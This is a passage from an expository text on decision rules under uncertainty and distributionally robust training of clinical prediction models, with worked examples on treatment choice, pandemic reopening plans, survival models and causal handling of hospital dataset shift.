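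A planner following maximin can often do no better than ignore the data and keep the old policy. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves this for problems where the old policy's worst possible result is the same across all states of nature as across only those in which the new policy is no better. In those states, no rule can do better than keeping the old policy, and adopting the new one after a lucky trial can only do harm. Even a foreign trial showing a benefit of 20 points would make no difference, because a maximin planner evaluates each rule by its worst state before seeing the data.

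The theorem's condition fails in the patient example, so maximin could recommend treatment there. Surveillance has its worst result (−3.00) at a risk of 30%, where treatment is better. At risks up to 20%, where treatment is no better, surveillance never scores below −2.00. Maximin is therefore biased towards the old policy when that policy's results are well understood and the new one could do harm, but not in every case.

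A minimax-regret planner uses the trial. Manski's result that such a planner always splits assumes an infinitely large trial, so that the range has no random error. With one real foreign trial, *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* shows that an all-or-nothing rule is still best if the possible difference between the two countries is less than about 1.25 times the trial's standard error. In our example, if the standard error is above 4 points, the planner would therefore adopt the policy for everyone when the estimate is positive and for nobody when it is negative.

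With a more precise trial, more than one rule achieves minimax regret, and the paper identifies the one that splits patients least often. This rule adopts the policy for everyone if the estimate is high enough, for nobody if it is low enough, and in between for a share of patients that rises linearly with the estimate. It splits patients only when the estimated range includes both benefit and harm, so it is easier to explain to a minister or a patient than the alternatives.

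Under the squared-regret criterion, the planner always treats some patients and leaves others untreated. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) shows that the 2.46 in its formula has to be smaller if the trial's patients may differ from the planner's. With an estimate two standard errors above zero, the planner treats 99% of patients under the original formula and 88% if the number falls to 1. The share treated moves closer to half as the possible difference between the two groups of patients widens.

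### Robust Decision Making

All these rules need a short list of options and a range for each result. But in a pandemic, a policy's results depend on many unknowns at once, and experts may disagree about how those unknowns interact. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making for such problems. Analysts use a computer model to find the conditions under which a policy would fail, and they wait until the end to consider how likely those conditions are.

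The first step is framing, in which the people involved list their goals, the policies they could adopt and the facts they are unsure of, and analysts build a model that links them. Suppose a group of hospitals is considering the sepsis alert from earlier, which catches 60% of cases, and wants a net benefit above zero. It doesn't know what share of future patients will have sepsis or how many patients without it will set off a false alert.

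Next, the analysts run each candidate policy through thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of values for the unknowns. They don't treat any of these futures as a forecast. Then they look for what the failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. For the sepsis alert, a formula is enough to find the conditions for failure. With false alerts again weighted at one-fifth, an alert with 90% specificity fails when fewer than 3.2% of patients have sepsis. At 96% specificity, it fails below 1.3%.

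With twenty unknowns, analysts need an algorithm to find the conditions under which a plan fails. *OSeMOSYS-RDM*, a tool for energy planning, uses the Patient Rule Induction Method, in which "patient" means gradual. The algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts off a thin slice at one end of one variable's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining futures. For example, it might find that a vaccination plan fails mostly when uptake is below 55% and immunity lasts less than eight months. If the plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and 150 of those failures are among the 180 futures that meet both conditions, then the conditions cover 75% of the failures, and the plan fails in 83% of the futures that meet them.

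The planners use the result to revise the policy, often by adding a warning sign to monitor and an action to take if it appears. For example, the hospitals could track their sepsis rate and raise the alert threshold if the rate falls towards 3%. Analysts then test the revised policy in the same futures and compare what each version gains and loses.

Probabilities matter only at this point, and rough ones may be enough. Suppose a plan is 2 points better than its rival in most futures but 10 points worse in those where uptake is low and immunity is short. The plan has the better average if the chance of those futures is below 2/12, or about 17%. Experts who put the chance at 3% and 10% can therefore agree on the plan without settling their dispute. If their estimates are 10% and 30%, the method shows what they disagree about but can't settle it.

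### California's reopening

*Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to COVID-19 restrictions. Under California's plan, which used fixed thresholds, a county could leave the strictest level only if it had fewer than seven new cases a day per 100,000 people and a low enough share of positive tests. On 1 February 2021, 99% of the state's population lived under the strictest level.

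The researchers described each of the 78 plans by its level of caution, which determines how quickly restrictions tighten as infections rise. At a caution of 6, close to California's actual rule, the strictest restrictions apply once about 1 in 1,200 people is infected. At 24 they apply at 1 in 4,800, and at 0.5 they don't apply until 1 in 100. Some plans kept the same caution throughout, while others lowered it on a set date or as more people got vaccinated.

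To build the futures, the researchers fitted a model of the epidemic to California's deaths in 2020, which gave them 100 plausible sets of values for factors such as disease progression and the effect of past restrictions. They combined each set with 200 samples of factors that nobody could estimate well at the time, including how far vaccines would prevent transmission, how long immunity would last, how many people would accept a vaccine and how they would behave afterwards. This produced 20,000 futures, and running each of the 78 plans in every future took 1.56 million runs.

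In each future, a plan's regret was calculated separately for deaths and for days of restrictions. The figure below is the 75th percentile of a plan's regrets across the futures, so its regret is no higher than that in three-quarters of them.

| Plan | Regret in deaths per 100,000 people | Regret in days of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Caution of 24 throughout | 0 | 252 |
| 24, halved on 10 March 2021 | 4 | 229 |
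| 12, halved on 4 July 2021 | 6 | 240 |
| 24, cut to a tenth on 4 July 2021 | 9 | 213 |
| 6 throughout (the baseline) | 12 | 238 |
| 6, halved on 10 March 2021 | 24 | 211 |
| 0.5 throughout | 93 | 73 |

The baseline has higher regret, in both deaths and days, than the plans that start at 24 and relax later. Cutting the caution to a tenth in July lowers the regret by 3 deaths and 25 days, and halving it in March lowers the regret by 8 deaths and 9 days. Starting at 6 and relaxing in March saves 27 days but doubles the regret in deaths. Every plan with constant caution, except the strictest and the most relaxed, was worse on both measures than some plan that changed over time.

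Nascimento de Lima and colleagues attribute this to vaccinating the most vulnerable first. As these people become immune, a smaller share of infections ends in death, so each day of restrictions prevents fewer deaths. That explanation doesn't depend on the exact numbers, which is a good reason to take the general result seriously.

The specific rankings are less secure. The 75th percentile doesn't reflect how bad outcomes are in the worst 5,000 futures, which a cautious planner may care about most. The researchers report that using other percentiles changed the rankings but not the conclusion about constant caution. The percentiles for deaths and days can also come from different futures, so a plan that does better on both in the table doesn't necessarily do better on both in any particular future.

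Counting futures also reintroduces probabilities. If the researchers had sampled more futures with short-lived immunity, the 75th percentile would have changed, even without new evidence about immunity. Robust Decision Making is less prone to this problem when analysts also describe the futures in which a plan fails. The California study did not report that step, so a governor could learn from it which plans did well but not which warning signs to watch for.

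The model is also limited because people in it don't become more careful on their own when infections rise, and the virus can never die out. The main comparison also counts a day of mild restrictions the same as a day of full shutdown. This could make plans that begin with a caution of 24 look better than they are, because they impose stricter levels at the same rate of infection. The researchers therefore also calculated lost income, but they left out long-term effects on education and mental health.

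### Later uses in health

Researchers have since applied the same approach to slower decisions. *Robust Decision Making in Health Policy* (2022), a RAND dissertation, includes a test of colorectal cancer screening strategies against uncertainty about how the disease develops. This seems a promising use, because researchers can't leave a growth in a patient's bowel for years to find out whether it turns into cancer.

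*Contributing to health system resilience during pandemics via purchasing and supply strategies* looks for purchasing policies that minimise shortages of protective equipment and ventilators when export bans and factory capacity are uncertain. Its method includes scenario discovery. *Incorporating social determinants of health into agent-based models of HIV transmission* recommends Robust Decision Making for HIV policy, where agencies often have competing priorities and poor data. These are simulations and proposals, so they can't show whether patients do better when a health system uses the method.

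### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a decision gives an unacceptable result. The decision-maker first sets a minimum acceptable result. An option's robustness is the largest distance *h* such that the option meets this minimum at every value within *h* of the estimate. Under the theory, the decision-maker should choose the most robust option.

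Suppose the best estimate of the risk is 12% for the patient choosing between surveillance and treatment. With the same utilities as before, the risk can be as high as 25% with surveillance or 30% with treatment before the utility falls below a minimum of −2.5. Subtracting the estimate gives a robustness of 13 percentage points for surveillance and 18 for treatment.

| Minimum acceptable utility | Robustness of surveillance | Robustness of treatment |
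|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 3 points | Fails at the estimate itself |
| −2.0 | 8 points | 8 points |
| −2.5 | 13 points | 18 points |

A patient who insists on a good result should choose surveillance, and one who mainly wants to avoid a very bad result should choose treatment. The theory needs no probabilities or limits on the risk, but its recommendation depends on the minimum result the patient will accept. This can help if she has a clear idea of what she could live with. If she doesn't, a doctor could get either recommendation by adjusting the minimum.

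The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory searches only around an estimate that, under severe uncertainty, may be badly wrong. Suppose a hospital expects to need 100 ventilators in a new pandemic. A fixed order gives acceptable results if the need turns out to be between 60 and 140, and a flexible contract does so between 70 and 400. The fixed order has a robustness of 40 and the contract only 30, so a hospital following info-gap theory would choose the fixed order. Yet the contract works over a far wider range, and in a new pandemic the hospital has little reason to trust its estimate.

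Sniedovich also showed that the robustness calculation is mathematically a form of maximin, specifically a "stability radius", a standard tool for studying small disturbances around a known value. *Lost in Projection*, which examines how climate risk assessments handle uncertainty, also describes info-gap theory in terms of "radii of stability".

Ben-Haim answers that info-gap theory seeks a result that is good enough over as large an error as possible, which is not a worst-case analysis. If nobody knows how wrong the estimate could be, there may be no worst case to find, and then ordinary maximin cannot be applied. Defenders add that a doubtful estimate may still be the best one available, and that it is useful to know how large an error a plan can tolerate.

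The mathematical point doesn't settle the dispute, because a calculation can have the form of maximin and still be used to answer a different question. The objection about searching near the estimate is more serious, but its importance depends on the problem. Searching near the estimate does no harm in the patient's case, where both options fail only if the risk is too high. Moving the estimate from 12% to 15% lowers both robustness figures by 3 points and leaves their order unchanged. It can do harm when a plan can fail because the true value is either too high or too low, as with the ventilators. In that case, the hospital should also test both plans over the whole range of needs it considers possible.

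## Can a model be trained for the worst plausible patient population?

Average-loss training fits a model to the patients in its training records. A developer who expects different patients can instead train the model to minimise its loss on whichever plausible population it handles worst. Researchers call this distributionally robust optimisation, and it applies Wald's maximin rule to training.

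The developer first chooses an ambiguity set, which contains the probability distributions that the model should be able to cope with. For any version of the model, some distribution in the set gives the largest expected loss. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that largest loss as small as possible. In symbols, with θ for the internal numbers and Q for a distribution in the set, the developer solves

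min over θ of [ max over Q of (expected loss of θ under Q) ].

If the set contains only the training data, this is the same as average-loss training.

### Three ways to draw the set

One method uses the same training patients but changes how much each of them counts. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, and none may count more than five times as much as in an ordinary average. The worst case is then the 200 patients with the highest losses. Training against this worst case protects any subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the patients, even if nobody has identified that subgroup. The method can't protect patients who are unlike anyone in the records.

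This method can distort predictions if the weights depend on outcomes as well as features. Suppose the 1,000 patients all have identical features and 100 of them fall ill, so the right prediction is 10%. The 200 highest losses then belong to the 100 who fell ill and 100 who stayed well. The worst case is therefore a population where half the patients fall ill, and under squared error the most robust prediction is 50%. That is sensible if the disease could become five times as common, but otherwise it greatly overstates the risk. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, describe a narrower set of weights that depend only on features, which protects against covariate shift alone. The prediction would then stay at 10%, though they note that this restriction makes the calculations harder.

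Another method considers every population within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training population. This distance is the smallest average change to patients' records that would turn one population into the other. If blood pressure is the only feature and the limit is 2 mmHg, the method includes a hospital where every reading is 2 mmHg higher and one where a tenth of the readings are 20 mmHg higher. It suits differences in equipment or recording because it allows values that no training patient had. But a limit large enough to include a very different hospital also includes many populations that could never exist.

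If the records show which hospital or group each patient came from, the developer can instead train for the worst mix of those groups. A mix's loss is a weighted average of its groups' losses, so the worst mix is always a single group, and training minimises the loss in whichever group does worst. This protects a hospital that supplied 5% of the training data and later becomes the model's only user. It doesn't protect against changes within a group, or against a new hospital whose patients aren't a mix of the existing groups.

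### The group algorithm

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a widely used algorithm for known groups. In outline, it works like this:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Calculate the model's average loss in each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × its loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
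4. Adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the weighted loss.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the results settle.

If two hospitals have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and the step size is 1, their weights go from 50% each to 40% and 60%. The second hospital's weight keeps rising as long as its loss is higher. Developers normally use much smaller steps so that one unrepresentative batch of patients doesn't shift the weights too far.

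Sagawa and colleagues found that the algorithm fails in very large neural networks, which can fit every training patient perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so no group stands out, even though the model may do much worse on new patients from some of them. They stopped the network from fitting the training data so closely by penalising large weights more heavily or ending training early. This raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, none of them medical. Much of the later work deals with unlabelled groups, which is the usual situation in hospital records.

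### Raw loss or regret?

The algorithm treats the group with the highest loss as the worst served. But a group can also have a high loss because its outcomes are hard to predict, and then giving it extra weight may do more harm than good.

Suppose hospital A supplies 90% of the patients, each with a 10% risk, and hospital B supplies the other 10%, each with a 50% risk. A model must give everyone the same prediction, and its loss is the squared error. Even predicting the true risk gives an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at B. The loss is higher at B because an event with even odds is harder to predict than a rare one. A prediction that differs from the true risk adds the square of the difference, and this excess loss is the model's regret at that hospital.

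| What training minimises | Prediction | Loss at A | Loss at B | Regret at A | Regret at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.14 | 0.092 | 0.380 | 0.002 | 0.130 |
| Worst regret | 0.30 | 0.130 | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Worst raw loss | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0 |

Training on average loss gives B almost no weight. Minimising the worst regret puts the prediction at 0.30, halfway between the two risks. Minimising the worst raw loss moves it to B's risk of 0.50, because B's loss is higher than A's at every prediction below that. Moving from 0.30 to 0.50 lowers the loss at B by 0.04 and raises it at A by 0.12. Patients at A then get a prediction five times their real risk, mainly because B's outcomes are noisier.

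The effect on patients depends on the treatment threshold. With the earlier utilities, where treatment is better above a risk of 20%, a prediction of 0.14 means no one is treated, and each patient at B loses 1.5 points. Predictions of 0.30 and 0.50 both lead to treatment for everyone, and each patient at A loses 0.5 points. With a threshold of 35%, only the prediction of 0.50 would lead to treatment. If the model could use the hospital as a feature, it could predict 0.10 at A and 0.50 at B. The conflict arises when it can't, for example because it will be used at a third hospital.

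Agarwal and Zhang, who proposed minimax regret for training, give a similar example with population means of 0.1 and 0.5. The first population has no noise, and the model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6. Minimising the worst raw loss selects 0.6, which has a largest regret of 0.21, while minimising the worst regret selects 0.3, which reduces the largest regret to 0.03.

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, developed a version for known groups and applied it to kidney transplant records from hundreds of centres. Their algorithm first fits a separate model to each group to find the lowest loss possible for that group. It then subtracts this loss from the shared model's loss before comparing the groups. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes Agarwal and Zhang's method as a simple modification of the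 algorithm from Sagawa and colleagues.

Subtracting the lowest possible loss is unreliable in small groups. A flexible model can fit 20 patients almost perfectly, so the lowest possible loss looks close to zero and the group's regret looks much larger than it is. Mo and colleagues' guarantee therefore weakens as the smallest group shrinks.

They also prove that in linear regression, if the features vary in the same way in every group, no single group can dominate the result unless all the groups have the same best model. The solution is the centre of the smallest region that contains every group's best model. In our example, adding eight hospitals with risks between 10% and 50% would leave the prediction at 0.30, but adding one with a risk of 90%, perhaps because of a coding error, would move it to 0.50. Minimax regret for a single patient depends on the ends of the range in the same way.

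Regret is not always the better target, either. Agarwal and Zhang describe a choice between three models for two populations, shown here with a small difference in their example set to 0.01:

| | Loss in population 1 | Loss in population 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects Model 2, although Model 3 is almost as good in population 1 and far better in population 2. Minimising the worst raw loss selects Model 3, which they consider arguably the right choice. Minimax regret passes over Model 3 because Model 1's perfect result in population 1 gives the other two models a large regret there. If Model 1 is removed, minimax regret also selects Model 3. For the same reason, adding surgery to one patient's options changed the choice between surveillance and treatment.

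Regret still seems the better default for clinical models, since training can't remove real unpredictability. But low regret doesn't mean that a hospital is well served. If outcomes at B are hard to predict only because B doesn't measure lactate, regret excludes the resulting loss as unavoidable, even though a blood test could reduce it. Developers who train on regret should therefore also publish each group's raw loss.

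### Survival models

Two recent studies tested worst-case training on clinical survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. Both started from the Cox model, the standard method since 1972, which estimates each patient's risk relative to the others. Their main measure was the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event first. Like AUROC, it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

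*Distributionally Robust Learning in Survival Analysis* (Jin, Wise and Paschalidis, 2025) uses a Wasserstein set to protect a Cox model against limited changes to patients' data. The paper compares this model with seven other methods, including a plain Cox model, three Cox models with penalties on large coefficients, and a survival forest, which averages many decision trees.

One experiment used records from 500 heart-attack patients, replacing between one and eight features with random numbers and averaging 50 trials at each level. Of the models compared, the robust one ranked patients best at the most severe levels. Random numbers are a crude substitute for data from a new hospital, though, because most measurements there would still be informative about the patient.

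Jin and colleagues' other dataset covered 8,739 women in the United States and Canada, with 189 variables for predicting miscarriage. They added noise to between 5% and 30% of the data and varied its severity. Across these tests, the robust model's C-index ranged from 0.562 to 0.569, and all the models were only modestly better than guessing. The robust model beat the plain Cox model by 0.007 to 0.016, but it never beat the best of the other methods by more than 0.006, and in one test a penalised Cox model scored very slightly higher. A gain of 0.006 means putting six more pairs of women in the right order out of every 1,000.

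Jin and colleagues show that protecting a Cox model against a Wasserstein set amounts to adding a penalty on large coefficients, multiplied by the size of the set. A small coefficient limits how far a changed measurement can move the prediction. This may explain why the penalised models came so close. Statisticians have used similar penalties for decades to prevent overfitting, so ordinary software may already provide much of the protection.

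### When the worst cases are errors

Worst-case training by reweighting has a particular problem with outliers. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong date of death, so that a very sick patient seems to have lived for another 20 years. A good model will predict this patient's survival badly, so the training will give the false record more weight.

In one simulation from *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026), 90% of the training patients came from a majority group, 8% came from a minority group with different risk factors, and 2% were outliers. An ordinary neural network reached a C-index of 0.753 overall, compared with 0.551 for an earlier reweighting method. The reweighting method also scored lower on the worst group, at 0.522 compared with 0.562.

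Kim and colleagues discard the most extreme losses before looking for the worst case. With 1,000 patients, a 5% trim and a 10% worst-case share, the procedure would discard the 50 patients with the highest losses and train on the next 95, which is 10% of the remaining 950. This selection is exact when each patient's loss can be calculated separately. In a Cox model, each loss depends on the other patients still being followed, so they adjust the trimming and worst-case weights gradually during training.

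They tested the method on METABRIC, a dataset of 1,793 breast cancer patients, and FLC, which covers 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county. They divided each dataset into four groups, METABRIC by age and oestrogen-receptor status and FLC by age and sex, and hid the groups during training. To create outliers, they took the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk (5% for neural networks) and replaced their survival times with ones that fit a low risk. The table gives the C-index in the worst group, averaged over ten runs.

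| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | Earlier reweighting method | Reweighting with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC, linear, with outliers | 0.501 | 0.574 | 0.613 |
| METABRIC, linear, without | 0.575 | 0.583 | 0.607 |
| METABRIC, neural, with outliers | 0.508 | 0.533 | 0.585 |
| METABRIC, neural, without | 0.584 | 0.574 | 0.575 |
| FLC, linear, with outliers | 0.618 | 0.626 | 0.631 |
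| FLC, linear, without | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| FLC, neural, with outliers | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.630 |
| FLC, neural, without | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.605 |

The gain is large for METABRIC with outliers. It is smaller or absent in the other rows, where most differences are well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 to 0.09). An older method that reduces the influence of outliers but doesn't look for a worst group reached 0.562 in the first row. So handling outliers well was enough to get about half of the improvement from 0.501 to 0.613.

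On FLC without outliers, the linear model also predicted survival probabilities less accurately. The average squared error rose from 0.093 to 0.120, while the worst group's C-index improved by 0.002. This fits the earlier example of 1,000 identical patients, where preparing for a sicker population made the predictions wrong for the actual one.

Trimming can remove patients with a rare form of a disease, because they can look just like data errors. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the results also depended heavily on how much was trimmed. With 500 training patients, 2% of them outliers, trimming 2% raised the worst group's C-index to 0.522, from 0.456 with an ordinary Cox model, but trimming 5% left it at 0.458. With 1,000 patients, trimming 1% gave 0.522 and trimming 2% gave only 0.455, so knowing the true share of outliers would not have been enough to find the best setting.

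In the METABRIC and FLC tests, the researchers kept outliers out of the data they used to choose such settings, but a hospital would have to choose the settings using records that contain errors. Neither team tested its model on patients from a different hospital, so the studies provide little evidence about the drops in performance that outside tests of sepsis and imaging models have found.

### Setting an acceptable loss instead

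A developer using a Wasserstein set has to choose its radius, meaning how far a patient population may be from the training data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) points out that this distance is abstract and hard to translate into real-world values. For example, few doctors could say whether a new hospital's patients are 0.05 or 0.5 units from the training data.

Robust satisficing ("satisficing" means looking for a result that is good enough) starts from a loss that the developer is willing to accept. It then seeks the model whose loss rises above that target most slowly as the population moves away from the training data. Formally, it finds the smallest number *k* such that, for every possible population,

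expected loss ≤ target + *k* × distance from the training data.

Researchers call *k* the model's fragility. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) applies the idea to repeated decisions and assigns infinite fragility to an action that can't meet the target even under the reference distribution.

Suppose model X has a loss of 0.10 on the training population, and the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of distance from that population. Model Y starts at 0.12 but rises by only 0.2 per unit. Only X meets a target loss of 0.11. Both meet a target of 0.13, and Y is then the better choice because it is less fragile. Distributionally robust optimisation would instead choose by radius, selecting Y if the radius is above 0.067.

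For many problems, robust optimisation and satisficing can produce the same model if the developer picks matching settings, according to work cited by Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. However, the two methods need different information. Li and colleagues find that robust optimisation works better when people know how large the shift will be but not its direction, while satisficing can be better when they know the direction but badly underestimate the size. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that satisficing generally did better on standard datasets when researchers tuned both methods by cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding back part of the training data for testing.

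*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) applies the target to the losses that occur instead of to their average. That could suit medicine, where a good average doesn't help a patient who is badly harmed. But Li and colleagues tested stock ordering, and none of this work shows a benefit for patients. An acceptable loss is also not always easier to specify than a radius. A hospital could decide how many missed sepsis cases it will tolerate, but hardly anyone would know what value to accept for a Cox model's loss.

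### Who decides which populations are plausible?

The main objection to all these methods is that the shape and size of the set are guesses. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) describes the usual practice. Researchers start with a model, worry that it may be wrong, use some mathematical distance to define a neighbourhood around it, and then act as if the truth must lie inside. They often don't say whether the neighbourhood contains every population they consider possible.

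Dominitz and Manski would begin with that list of populations. They define a state of nature as a pair of populations, the one that produced the training data and the one the doctor wants to make predictions about. For each pair, a computer draws many training samples from the first population and calculates the method's expected regret in the second. They judge the method by its maximum regret across the pairs.

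In the earlier example of the doctor with ten past patients, treating if at least two of the ten fell ill gave a maximum regret of 0.14 when the old patients had exactly the same risk as the new one. If the old patients came from another hospital, where the risk could be up to 10 percentage points higher or lower, the maximum regret rises to 0.34. This happens when the new patient's risk is 6% and the old patients' was 16%. Treating only if at least three fell ill was clearly worse when the risks were the same (0.19), but is about equally good when they can differ (0.34).

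Using the records is still better than choosing surveillance with no data, which has a maximum regret of 0.50. But the doctor would do slightly better by ignoring the records and treating at random with a probability of 40%, which has a maximum regret of 0.30. The doctor could never discover this by testing the rule on more patients from the old hospital. Dominitz and Manski criticize cross-validation for the same reason, and Jin and colleagues used it to help choose their radius.

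They go further and argue that such tests "cannot yield generalizable lessons". A reviewer of their paper objected that machine learning had produced breakthroughs nobody would have imagined 15 years earlier. They replied that these came mainly from more data, faster computers and new methods such as deep neural networks, not from the way researchers test them. Their criticism is fair when the test patients come from the same place as the training patients, but too strong for external validation, which revealed that the first Epic sepsis model performed poorly in Michigan.

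The larger problem is that nobody can yet carry out their proposal for a realistic clinical model. They discuss a heart-attack model built from almost 250,000 emergency visits and more than 16,000 patient features, and accept that their calculation is not yet feasible at that scale. They also accept that robust optimisation fits within their framework if the researcher will defend the enlarged set as a list of everything possible. The disagreement is therefore more about whether the set comes from knowledge of patients or from convenience than about the mathematics.

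One reply, from Mo and colleagues, is to learn the set from data. They treat the hospitals in the records as a sample from all the hospitals that could exist, and prove that, under certain conditions, the worst regret in the sample approaches the worst possible regret as the number of hospitals grows. This can take many hospitals. If 5% of hospitals are of a type that the model serves badly, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, while a sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance. The argument fails if the sample isn't random, for example because only large teaching hospitals share their records.

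Li and colleagues propose setting the radius from whatever people know about the coming shift. They show that a larger radius reduces the harm from a shift until the set includes the new population, while the loss from being cautious keeps growing. They also point out that most existing theory makes the radius shrink towards zero as the training data grow, which protects against overfitting but not against a different hospital. In Jin and colleagues' formula, for example, 100 times as many patients would make the smallest safe radius ten times smaller, even though collecting more scans at the old hospital doesn't make a new hospital's scanners more similar to the old ones.

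Every method has to guess how the patient population might shift, because reliable learning is generally impossible if the shift could be anything. A developer can make this guess easier to check by describing the possible shifts in clinical terms, such as "sepsis rates from 2% to 8%" or "blood pressure readings up to 5 mmHg too high", and by showing how the model changes when those limits change. Doctors can dispute limits like these, which they can't do with a radius of 0.1. The limits can also be tighter if there is causal evidence that some relationships will stay the same.

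## Can causal knowledge show which relationships will carry over to a new hospital?

Sometimes it can, because a disease tends to affect the body similarly everywhere, while hospitals differ in when they order tests, which scanners they use and which patients they accept. But hospital records mix the effects of disease with those of hospital practice. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) found that the timing of test orders predicted survival more accurately than the test results did for 118 of 174 tests.

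### A small causal diagram

A causal diagram uses arrows to connect each variable to the variables it directly affects. For example, a diagram might have arrows from the severity of a patient's illness to blood lactate level, the doctor's decision to order a lactate test, and death. The hospital's testing policy would have an arrow only to the doctor's decision.

Suppose two hospitals each have 200 severely ill patients, of whom 30% die, and 800 mildly ill patients, of whom 5% die. Lactate is high in 70% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Hospital A measures lactate in 80% of its severe cases and 10% of its mild ones, while hospital B measures it in half of each group.

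| Share who die | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 22% | 10% |
| Untested patients | 6% | 10% |
| Patients with a high result | 27% | 17% |
| Patients with a normal result | 16% | 7% |

An order for the lactate test is a strong sign of danger at hospital A but has no predictive value at hospital B. Dropping the order from the model does not fully solve the problem, because only tested patients have a result. Patients with a high result have a 27% risk at A and a 17% risk at B, even though lactate behaves the same way at both hospitals.

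Treatments can cause the same problem. Butler and colleagues give the example of donepezil, a dementia drug. At a clinic that prescribes it only for advanced symptoms, a prescription predicts severe dementia soon afterwards. The link is weaker at a clinic that prescribes it at the first signs of dementia.

### Dropping or adjusting for unstable predictors

If hospital A's records show how ill each patient was, a developer can adjust for its testing policy. The developer counts each tested severe case 1.25 times (1/0.8) and each tested mild case 10 times (1/0.1), so that the tested patients represent all of A's patients. Patients with a high result then have a 17% risk, as they do at B.

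Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, developed a general method called graph surgery:

1. Draw the causal diagram, including causes that nobody recorded.
2. Mark the variables that hospitals may produce differently, such as prescriptions.
3. Delete the arrows into those variables, as if someone had set their values from outside.
4. Find the predictions in the altered diagram that the training data are enough to calculate, and keep the one that does best on held-out patients.

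One example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Aspirin relieves pain, and some doctors prescribe it to smokers, who are more likely to get lung cancer. The records don't include smoking. If the model dropped aspirin, the link between pain and cancer would still depend on who takes aspirin. If it dropped pain as well, it would have no predictors left. Graph surgery keeps both but uses aspirin only to interpret the pain.

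Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Among aspirin users, 40% of those with cancer have chest pain, compared with 5% of those without. Chest pain then multiplies the odds of cancer by eight, which raises the risk from 10% to 47%. Now suppose that, at the training hospital, 60% of patients with cancer take aspirin but only 20% of the others do. A model trained to minimize average loss would also treat aspirin use as evidence of cancer, which would triple the odds and raise the risk to 73%. That figure is correct at the training hospital but much too high at a hospital where smokers are no more likely than other patients to get aspirin.

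Graph surgery can work with data from a single hospital, but it assumes that the diagram is correct and that everything not marked as changing stays the same. Hidden causes can also make the calculation impossible. If hospital A's records contained no information about severity, the developer could not calculate the weights of 1.25 and 10.

Few people could draw a full causal diagram of intensive care. In *I-SPEC*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) therefore used statistical tests to learn part of one from data on 24,787 patients at three hospitals. They added a simulated feature, the time of day of laboratory tests, so that morning tests predicted death at hospital 1 and night tests predicted it at hospital 3. They then trained three models on data from hospital 1.

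| AUROC for predicting death | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 18 features | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protects against every shift found | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Protects against two chosen shifts | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Twelve features seemed to differ between the hospitals. A model protected against all 12 differences could use only seven predictors and performed worst at every hospital. Subbaswamy and Saria instead protected against just two, test timing and type of admission, because they reasoned that differences in physiology could reflect real differences in care. This selective model beat the ordinary one by only 0.01 to 0.02 at the other hospitals, even though the researchers had built in a reversal to make the ordinary model fail. They also used data from all three hospitals to learn the diagram, so hospitals 2 and 3 were not entirely new.

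The experiment also shows why developers can't simply restrict a model to the causes of the outcome. Of the ten features directly linked to death in the learned diagram, only age was a cause. The other nine shared hidden causes with death, so a model limited to causes would have had to predict from age alone.

Developers can sometimes erase an unstable predictor from images. Dermatologists often draw marks around suspicious moles, and a melanoma model can learn to recognise the marks. Butler and colleagues suggest using image-editing models to remove the marks from the training images.

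### Looking for links that hold at every site

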